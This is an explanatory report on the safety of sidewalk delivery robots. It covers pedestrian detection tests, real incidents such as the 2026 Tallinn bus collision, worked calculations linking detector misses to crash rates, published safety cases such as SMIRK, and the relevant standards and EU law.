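Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues evaluated three commercial robots in Germany between 2023 and 2025 (*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, 2026). A waist-high robot from Angsa collected cigarette butts and bottle caps in a park. A sweeping robot from Adlatus cleaned an underpass at Ulm's main station. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, recommended books in a library, but it never left its charging station, so its safety tests don't show how well it avoids people.

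Existing test objects for factory machines represent parts of adults, such as legs, but not children or walking aids, so the team made its own test objects for the park robot.

| Test object | Shape | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Standing five-year-old | 1 m tall, 12 cm wide, tapering to 4.5 cm at the ground | Dull cloth or denim |
| Squatting five-year-old | Cylinder 50 cm tall and 30 cm wide | Dull cloth or denim |
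| Hiking pole | Pipe 125 cm long and 2 cm wide | Dull cloth or denim |
| Leg of a charcoal grill | Pipe 55 cm long and 1.1 cm wide | Chrome |

A robot that ignores a hiking pole may make its owner fall, and one that knocks over a grill may scatter embers.

The park robot has a camera that records colour and distance, and a bumper that responds to contact. The camera detected the objects "in most instances" but missed the grill leg. Memmesheimer and colleagues don't give the number of trials or separate results for each object, so the test provides no detection rate for children. Even ten detections in ten trials would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26%.

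The grill leg is hard to detect with any camera. With the 554-pixel focal length from the earlier examples, it would be only 3 pixels wide at two metres, and chrome mostly reflects its surroundings. Safety laser scanners can also have difficulty detecting such a thin, shiny pipe.

The bumper is the park robot's only certified safety device. The camera may keep the robot from hitting a child, but it isn't certified, so the developers have to show that the bumper alone prevents serious injury.

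The bumper responds only after the robot has touched someone, so the force of the impact matters. The team drove the robot at 0.3 m/s into measuring devices that imitate the give of human tissue. Under remote control the robot drove faster, and the impact force exceeded the acceptable limit. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the same robot at 2.2 m/s would hit with

(2.2 / 0.3)² ≈ 54 times the energy

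A bumper is therefore a poor main safeguard for a sidewalk robot at full speed.

The underpass robot, which has a certified laser scanner, detected various objects and stopped in time, including in a test with a black cylinder based on the standard for commercial floor-cleaning machines. It also stopped at the edge of a staircase. The emergency stop buttons on both cleaning robots worked immediately. The team did not calculate the reliability of the underpass robot's complete safety function. They report tests with child-sized figures only for the park robot, so the study doesn't show whether the certified scanner would detect a child more reliably than the uncertified camera.

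All these safety tests took place in controlled areas, on an artificial lawn and in a closed-off part of the underpass. The team did not repeat them when the robots worked in public, reasoning that the robots had not changed. This is a weak reason, since the surroundings had changed. According to the study, the robots were also under continuous development, and nobody systematically recorded their software versions.

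In a public park in Munich, a litter-collecting robot missed some litter because it steered around people. This suggests that it noticed at least some of them, but the team didn't count how often it failed to. A log of detected pedestrians couldn't provide that count, because it would omit anyone the robot missed and could include things that weren't people. The robot's litter log had the same weaknesses. For the same run, it listed 219 collected items, mostly litter that was already in the park, but it couldn't show that the robot had missed 7 of the 23 items the team had placed. The software had also counted rotten leaves as cigarette butts.

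### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn on a red light. A city bus braked sharply but hit it, and standing passengers fell. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that Tallinn Transport, which runs the bus, put the number of injured at up to nine. The severity of their injuries is unclear. ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* reports that nobody on the bus asked for an ambulance and that one passenger later filed a health complaint.

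The robot misread a traffic signal, so detecting every pedestrian would not have prevented the collision. The case is evidence about camera perception at night, but not about failures to detect people.

Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, gave several reasons for the error: it was dark, a lit advertisement stood behind the traffic lights, and the signals for pedestrians and cars were aligned from the robot's position. The robot could therefore have confused one light with another. El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, also reports in English that the robot's light sensor did not work properly. But its Spanish version, *Un robot de reparto cruzó en rojo, chocó y huyó*, refers to the robot's light sensitivity, as does La Nación's *Un colectivo chocó con un robot repartidor y varios pasajeros resultaron heridos*. This could mean that the camera's exposure or the software handled bright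 lights in the dark badly. Unlike a broken sensor, a weakness in the software could affect the whole fleet rather than one robot. Starship says it will mainly improve the software, which fits poor handling of bright lights better than a broken sensor but doesn't prove it.

Aaviksoo also said that the robot may have decided to cross partly because no vehicles were approaching it. The bus came anyway, so the robot either failed to detect it or started to cross while the bus was still too far away. Suppose the road is 10 metres wide, the robot crosses at 2.2 m/s and the bus travels at 40 km/h, or 11 m/s. The bus then covers

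11 × 10 / 2.2 = 50 m

while the robot is on the road. A robot that needs to detect pedestrians only a few metres away on the pavement has to detect vehicles at least 50 metres away before it crosses.

No independent finding on the cause had appeared by late November 2026. The police were investigating, and Starship had begun an internal inquiry. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, relies on press reports and links to no document from a regulator or court. The only explanation of the error comes from Starship, the robot's maker. Starship kept its robots away from the junction during its inquiry, which prevents a repeat there but not at other junctions with similar lights and advertisements.

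In an earlier collision, in Tallinn in 2017, a Starship robot and a car collided on a crossing where the robot had a green light. According to Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus*, the company said that the robot's sensor had detected the car, but the robot kept going because it had the right of way. Perception worked, and the decision to keep driving led to the collision. Without the robot's internal data, an observer could easily have blamed the sensors.

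### Broken glass in Chicago

Two delivery robots broke glass panels in Chicago bus shelters in March 2026. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports that a Serve Robotics robot drove into one panel on a Sunday and a Coco Robotics robot broke another the following Tuesday. Nobody was injured. Coco gives its robots' top speed as about 5 miles per hour, or 2.2 m/s, the same speed as the sidewalk robot in the earlier examples.

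Neither company had published a cause when these reports appeared. Coco had started an internal investigation, and Serve told reporters it was reviewing the incident. *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, attributes the crashes to failures in the robots' AI navigation. However, the entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD warns against treating the database as its official view. Anyone counting causes from such entries would record a navigation failure that no investigator had confirmed.

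Glass is a plausible reason. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) cites University of Pennsylvania engineers who explain that clean glass is harder to see than a dirty surface, though this is a general explanation, not a finding about either robot. Clear glass lets most light through, so a camera mainly records the scene behind it, and a detector trained to find people and vehicles would not be expected to draw a box around an empty panel. Much of a lidar's light also passes through the glass or reflects away from the sensor. Ultrasound bounces off glass, so an ultrasonic sensor could help when the robot faces the panel squarely.

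These crashes may still matter for people. If someone stands behind a glass panel, the detector can draw a correct box around them while the robot drives into the glass, because the box doesn't show whether the space in front of the person is free.

### Stopping in the wrong place

ZDNet Korea reports that a Coco robot stopped on a railway track in Miami in January 2026 and was destroyed when a train hit it. The article gives no cause, so it's unclear whether the robot had lost power, become stuck or stopped because of a sensor warning. Whatever the cause, standing still left it in the path of a train that couldn't steer around it.

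The Tallinn robot may also have stopped in a dangerous place. La Nación describes a video in which the robot brakes twice while crossing and the bus hits it during the second stop, but Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026) says the robot crossed without stopping. If La Nación is right, braking in the middle of the road may have kept the robot in front of the bus. Before crossing, a robot should therefore check that it can reach the other side even if its camera or detector fails on the way.

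Moving away after a collision can be dangerous too. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a full-size driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Investigators hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and was programmed to leave the traffic lane after side collisions. A camera recorded the woman's legs, but the software did not classify or track them as part of a person.

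A small robot weighs far less than a car, but it could make the same kind of mistake. Someone lying against its wheels may be outside its camera's view. After any contact, the robot should stay still until an operator or a dependable sensor confirms that nobody is touching it or underneath it. On a road or railway, the operator has to check quickly because waiting there is also dangerous.

In Tallinn, Starship says the robot contacted its support team, which moved it off the road to the kerb, where it waited for about ten minutes. Tallinn Transport says the robot left the scene. Aaviksoo told ERR News that the situation had seemed clear because the bus had driven on and the team saw no police or rescue vehicles. The injured passengers were inside the bus, where the robot's cameras may not have shown them. Estonian rules require the operator to report an injury if they can recognise it, for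 instance through a camera, so an injury can go unreported if the camera has a poor view.

### A pedestrian detected but not recognised

A full-size car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian in March 2018 although its sensors had detected her in time. Uber was testing automated driving software on the car, and the woman was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 19 m/s, the car was then more than 100 metres away. With a deceleration of 7 m/s², it would have needed only

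19² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26 m

to brake to a standstill.

The software changed its classification of the pedestrian several times, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane. The system was also not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing.

The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response by one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene but had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks.

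A sidewalk robot could fail in the same way if its tracker requires three detections of the same class in a row. The detector may label someone pushing a bicycle, a pram or a walking frame "person" in one frame and "bicycle" in the next, which would restart the count. The tracker should keep the object's path when its class changes. A lidar check that ignores obstacle type, like the one in *Perception Simplex*, avoids the problem.

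In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving, could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. This is the task of the image monitors described earlier. The inquiry followed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian, but opening it did not establish that the software was defective.

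### Why collision reports give no accident rate

Collision reports can reveal ways of failing that developers had overlooked, such as an advertisement behind a traffic light. They can't show how often those failures happen unless the operator also publishes how far its robots drove and reports every collision:

collision rate = all collisions / distance driven

Both numbers are usually uncertain. Estonia's Transport Administration told ERR News that its database contained no accidents in which a delivery robot had injured or killed anyone, but that such accidents may have gone unreported to the police. Other cases become public only in court. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions a 73-year-old woman in Arizona who is suing Starship, alleging that a robot knocked her down and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. If true, her case illustrates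 the danger of a missed pedestrian more closely than the Tallinn collision does, but the allegation doesn't show whether the robot's detector had failed.

Incomplete reporting can reverse a comparison between two companies. Suppose each company's robots drive 100,000 km. The first company has 10 collisions and reports all of them, while the second has 20 and reports 5. The second company's reported collision rate is then half the first's, although its actual rate is twice as high.

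Companies sometimes publish the distance their robots have driven but count only one kind of collision. After the Chicago crash, Coco said that its robots had driven more than a million miles on deliveries and that none had previously hit "a structure like this". That statement doesn't cover collisions with people, cars or the train in Miami. Even for bus shelters, one collision in a million miles is consistent with a true rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 per million miles.

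In 2017, Starship said its robots had crossed roads a million times worldwide and that the collision with the car was the first it knew of in Estonia. The company had no worldwide catalogue of collisions between its robots and cars, so dividing that one collision by a million crossings would not give a meaningful collision rate.

Even a complete rate per mile would leave out how many people the robots met. A robot delivering meals outside bars at night has many more chances to fail to detect a pedestrian than one driving through empty streets at noon. To estimate the risk to pedestrians, operators would have to report encounters as well as distance, with separate figures for day, night and bad weather. They would also need to review recordings by hand to count the times a robot failed to detect someone who then stepped aside.

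## Arguing that the robot is safe enough

Before a robot drives among people, its developers have to argue that it is safe enough. They usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The broader term is assurance case, which can also cover other qualities such as security. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) warns that an argument that convinces in one setting may not convince in another, and that some evidence comes from untrustworthy methods.

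The hardest part of the argument is often linking the detector's test scores to the harm the robot could do. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) doesn't make this link. The templates give sample claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that YOLOv3 recognises traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but they don't explain how the recognition rate affects the crash rate.

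### A safety case for a sidewalk robot

The table outlines a safety case for the sidewalk robot from the earlier examples. The target and the failure rates are assumptions.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot drives into a person |
| Operational design domain (the conditions it is meant for) | Pavements in daylight, no heavy rain, no road crossings, up to 2.2 m/s |
| Target | At most one such collision per 100,000 hours |
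| Detection range | 7 metres |
| Permitted misses | The camera fails to confirm at most 1 person in 1,000 in time |
| Evidence | About 3,000 different people recorded, all confirmed in time |
| Monitor | Warns of dark, dirty or old images |
| Response | The robot slows down and relies on its range sensor, or stops |
| Remaining risk | People stepping out of doorways, both sensors failing together |

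The target determines how often the camera may miss a person. Suppose that ten times an hour, someone is in the robot's way and doesn't step aside. That makes a million encounters in 100,000 hours, and the target allows only one of them to end in a collision. If the range sensor fails to stop the robot in one encounter in 1,000, and the two sensors fail independently, the camera may also fail in one in 1,000.

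The required detection range depends on the stopping distance. The brakes take hold 0.21 seconds after the camera starts capturing the last image that lets the robot stop in time. The robot needs 1.7 metres to stop, a person walking towards it covers 1.8 metres, and half a metre should remain between them, so that image must be taken at 4 metres or more. The robot and the person approach each other at 3.6 m/s, so a detector that works from 7 metres gets about ten images before that point.

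The tracker needs three detections in a row among those ten images. The table gives the chance that it doesn't get them, both for independent misses and for clustered misses, where 90% of misses are followed by another.

| Frames missed | Independent misses | Clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 3% |

If the camera may fail for at most 0.1% of people, a detector that misses 5% of frames meets that limit when its misses are independent but exceeds it thirtyfold when they cluster. The developers should therefore count the people the camera fails for rather than the frames it misses. To show with 95% confidence that it fails for fewer than one person in 1,000, they need to test it on about 3,000 different people without a failure.

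The developers need separate evidence that the sensors fail independently. If heavy spray blinded the camera and the range sensor together in one encounter in 10,000, the collision rate would be about 100 times the target. The monitor has to detect such conditions, and the developers have to test it in those conditions. A person who steps out of a doorway two metres ahead never appears in the ten images, so the robot has to pass doorways slowly.

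### From missed frames to a crash

Salay and colleagues work through such a calculation for a full-size car approaching a stopped car. The moving car's detector uses lidar and processes ten frames per second. After nine consecutive misses, the tracker loses the stopped car and the moving car stops braking. They concluded from calculations and simulations that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five more frames, can make a crash unavoidable in the worst case. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses.

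Suppose the detector misses the stopped car in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of 14 in a row from a given frame is

0.1¹⁴ = 10⁻¹⁴

If each miss is followed by another 90% of the time, the chance is

0.1 × 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.025

The overall miss rate is 10% in both cases, so a test that only counts missed frames cannot tell them apart.

Salay and colleagues more cautiously assumed that any 14 misses, consecutive or not, during an approach of up to 55 frames always cause a crash. They also raised the measured miss rates to allow for chance in a small sample.

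| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Rate used | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

Only about 4% of scenes are crowded, but they contribute 89% of the calculated risk, even though the detector did no worse in them than in other scenes. Because there were only 67 frames of crowded scenes, the allowance for chance more than doubled the miss rate used in the calculation. Recording more crowded scenes would therefore probably lower the calculated risk considerably.

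Combining the results from the two kinds of scene gives an upper limit of about one crash in 10,000 approaches. If there is a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres, that is one crash per 5,000 km. The true rate could be much lower, but a limit this high would not justify putting the car on the road, and it covers only one hazard.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues admit that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If the detector never detected one stopped car in 1,000, the chance of a crash per approach would rise by 0.001, ten times the calculated limit, even though the miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

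### Rules that describe where a detector works

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the vehicle out of conditions where its detector often fails, but they have to find those conditions first. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor that learns these conditions as human-readable rules. The paper applies the monitor to the stopped-car case, using the camera detector YOLOv5x6 and images from BDD100k.

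The monitor describes each image by eight conditions: weather, type of scene, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness, and whether the image is blurry or low in contrast. It groups similar images, and each group has a typical example, or prototype. How strongly an image belongs to a group depends on its distance from the prototype:

membership = 1 / (1 + distance² / σ²)

Here σ measures how widely the group spreads. An image at the prototype has a membership of 1, and one at a distance of σ has a membership of 0.5. The rules are "fuzzy" because membership is gradual. When an image resembles a rule's prototype, the rule uses a formula based on the image's conditions to predict whether the detector will miss something.

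The monitor learns from one image at a time. It predicts whether the detector fails, compares the prediction with the true result, and adjusts the group. If no existing group is close enough, it starts a new one, and it merges or removes groups that contribute little. It doesn't need access to the detector's internals, and it can keep learning when developers retrain the detector.

After 6,127 images, the monitor had formed ten groups of images. It rated the detector as unreliable in two of them, one typified by a very dark city street on a clear night and the other by a city street on an overcast day. Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the operational design domain. But the written exclusions give only the brightness, contrast and clearness of the two prototypes, not ranges, so a developer would still have to decide, for example, how dark a street must be to be excluded.

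They then put the remaining eight groups into the safety-case template by Salay and colleagues:

0.23 (miss rate) × 0.0022 (stopped cars per frame) × 1 (crashes per miss) ≈ 0.0005 crashes per frame

Taken literally, this allows a crash about every 2 km. It treats every miss as a crash, although the case the paper describes requires 14 misses. The 23% also doesn't fit the paper's later test, in which the detector missed an object directly ahead in only about 0.5% of the images, so it may include objects that were not in the car's way. The paper sets no acceptable crash rate and leaves that judgement to a safety expert. The example shows how to fill in the template, but it doesn't support a claim that the car is safe.

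They also tested the rules as a runtime monitor on images within the permitted conditions and compared the rules with other classifiers. The table shows only misses directly ahead of the car, as percentages of all test images.

| Monitor | Misses caught | Misses not caught | Needless warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
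| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The fuzzy monitor gave few needless warnings but caught none of the dangerous misses. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which claims that it improved safety more than the other monitors did. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the detector already working in favourable conditions. The percentages correspond to only about a dozen dangerous misses, so the ranking of the monitors could also be due to chance. The first two columns should add up to the same total for every monitor, because the detector is the same, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%.

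The fuzzy monitor caught about 4% of all missed objects. About 55% of its warnings were right, compared with about 41% for random warnings. Its rules may help developers describe where a detector performs poorly, but these results do not justify relying on them as a safeguard.

### A published safety case for a pedestrian brake

Companies rarely publish complete safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 documents and other pieces of evidence on requirements, data, training, testing and deployment.

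SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately limited to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. A radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A small YOLOv5 detector then checks whether the object is a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects objects that differ too much from the training data. The table compares the main requirements with the results on 208,884 test images.

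| Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% of pedestrians found within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false alarms per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK needed the anomaly detector to meet the limit on false alarms, but the detector raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. With the detector, SMIRK fails the last requirement as originally written. Borg and colleagues report a pass because they applied a limit of 3% instead of the original 1%.

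The averages also don't show which people were missed. The test images show a woman, a child and a male road worker. Of the 2,762 misses that the anomaly detector added, 2,546 were of the road worker, probably because nobody in the training images looked like him. All the added misses were within 50 metres. If the three figures appeared equally often at that distance, SMIRK missed the road worker in about 9% of his images there, which is above the 7% limit. The anomaly detector also never rechecks an object it has rejected, so after one wrong rejection SMIRK ignores that person for the rest of the approach.

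In the simulator, SMIRK passed all 25 pedestrian scenarios, because it only had to start braking to pass. Two still ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. In the other, braking reduced the speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. Requiring only braking is reasonable for an emergency brake but would not be enough for a robot that has to stop by itself.

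Borg and colleagues admit several gaps. The simulated scenes vary little, all pedestrians have the same radar signature, and the anomaly detector is so unreliable at close range that they switch it off below 10 metres. They also leave out deliberate attacks. Their industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that could suggest liability. The paper states that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

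SMIRK also balances false alarms against missed pedestrians differently from a sidewalk robot. Its designers considered needless braking hard to control, whereas a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian. A sidewalk robot has no driver, and its sudden stops endanger fewer people, so it should not let an anomaly detector overrule the detection of a person.

### How much driving without a collision proves

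A company may want to skip these calculations and point to its record. If collisions happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in n hours is

e^(−λn)

If the robot averages λ collisions per hour, the chance that it has none in n hours is 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without a collision, the company can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n per hour. For example, a thousand hours without a collision are still consistent with a rate of almost three collisions per thousand hours.

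To support a target of one collision per 100,000 hours, the robots have to drive 300,000 hours without one. A fleet of 100 robots that each drive ten hours a day needs about ten months to do this. For a target of one per million hours, the same fleet would need about eight years. If there is one collision, the required driving time increases by over 50%, to 470,000 hours for the first target.

The hours also have to be independent and similar to future use. A hundred robots in the same sunny district provide less information than the formula assumes, and their record is weak evidence of safety on winter evenings elsewhere. A new version of the detector may fail in new ways, so the company can't simply add the new version's hours to the old version's.

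Developers can test how a robot handles rare faults by causing them deliberately. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) describes tests in which driving software ran on a Jetson board connected to a traffic simulator while the camera lost frames. A simulated car completed 97% of its overtaking manoeuvres with 1% of frames lost, but only 55% with 10% lost. Its success at following another vehicle fell only from 99.6% to 94.2%. Such tests show what happens when a fault occurs, but developers still need other evidence of how often it occurs.

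### Doubts about safety arguments

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. External reviewers help, but they typically take part only occasionally, mostly towards the end. The paper therefore recommends that developers systematically look for defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt each claim, and record how they dealt with them.

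*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes defeaters that suggest a claim is false from those that only weaken the support for it. For the sidewalk robot, a recording in which the camera never confirms a child in its path is evidence against the claim that it confirms enough people. Learning that all 3,000 people in the test were adults doesn't contradict the claim, but it removes the support for applying it to children. A reviewer can also write a counter-case, which argues that the robot is unsafe. The missed road worker would be good evidence to start with in a counter-case for SMIRK.

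Some methods assign a number to the confidence in a whole safety case. *Safe AI* (2022) argues that relying on such numbers is unjustified without strong evidence that they are trustworthy. The 95% in the 3/n rule has a clear meaning, but it accounts only for chance, not for a wrong assumption about independence. *SCAV'18* (2018), a workshop report on automated vehicles, points out that safety cases typically express the judgement of expert committees, and that both the evidence and the reasoning can introduce uncertainty. Even so, a written argument gives critics something specific to check. For example, readers can see the problem with SMIRK's road worker only because Borg and colleagues published their results for each group of pedestrians.

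### What the standards and laws require

No single standard settles whether a sidewalk robot is safe. The best-known ones apply to cars or to robots that help people at home.

| Standard | Edition | Subject | Use for a sidewalk robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Faults in the electronics and software of road vehicles | Outside its scope, but useful for analysing faults |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Road vehicles that are dangerous without any fault | Outside its scope, but it addresses missed people directly |
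| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles | Outside its scope, but useful for training data and tests |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products | A useful checklist, written mainly for vehicles |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 | Personal care robots | Closest for indoor service robots, less so for deliveries |

ISO 26262 covers a frozen camera, while ISO 21448 covers a working camera and detector that miss someone at dusk. Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the system if the risk is too high and test it in known dangerous situations. They then search for unknown ones and estimate how much risk remains. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

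ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on the data, training and monitoring of learned components. UL 4600 requires a safety case and lists the topics the safety case has to address, but it doesn't set a maximum collision rate. ISO 13482 covers robots that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry people. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly, so developers should check for a new edition before relying on the 2014 text.

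In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent assessment for certain safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Developers may disagree over whether this requirement covers a detector that stops learning before the robot is sold.

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses. A manufacturer has to check the amended text to see whether these duties apply to its robot in addition to the machinery rules.

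### Certifying a range sensor instead of the detector

A manufacturer can try to avoid certifying the neural network by giving the safety function to a simpler device. A certified laser scanner stops the robot for anything in a protective zone, including people the camera misses, and the robot uses the camera only to plan a smooth route. The manufacturer then has to certify the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes instead.

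This works only if the zone is long enough. For a robot moving at 2.2 m/s, the zone has to be about 3.5 metres long to allow for an approaching person, and on a busy pavement somebody would nearly always be in it. At 0.5 m/s, 0.8 metres is enough, but a 500-metre delivery takes 17 minutes instead of four.

Letting the camera slow the robot down earlier does not weaken the scanner's protection, because a missed detection leaves the scanner's zone unchanged. If the camera could also shorten the zone when it detects only a bush or a wall, a person mistaken for a bush would lose that protection. The manufacturer would then have to include the detector in the safety function, because its output would determine whether the scanner can stop the robot.

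The scanner also leaves several hazards uncovered:

- Anything above or below its scanning plane, such as someone lying on the ground.
- Glass, and steps down, which a horizontal scan can't detect.
- People who walk into the side or back of the robot, or trip over it while it stands still.
- Traffic signals and distant vehicles at crossings.

More sensors and a suitable body shape can reduce the first three. A short-range scanner can't make a crossing safe, and the collision in Tallinn showed that a camera software error at a crossing can injure people who are not near the robot. The manufacturer can leave crossings out of the operational design domain or have a remote operator approve each one. If the robot itself decides when to cross, the safety case must also cover the camera and its software.
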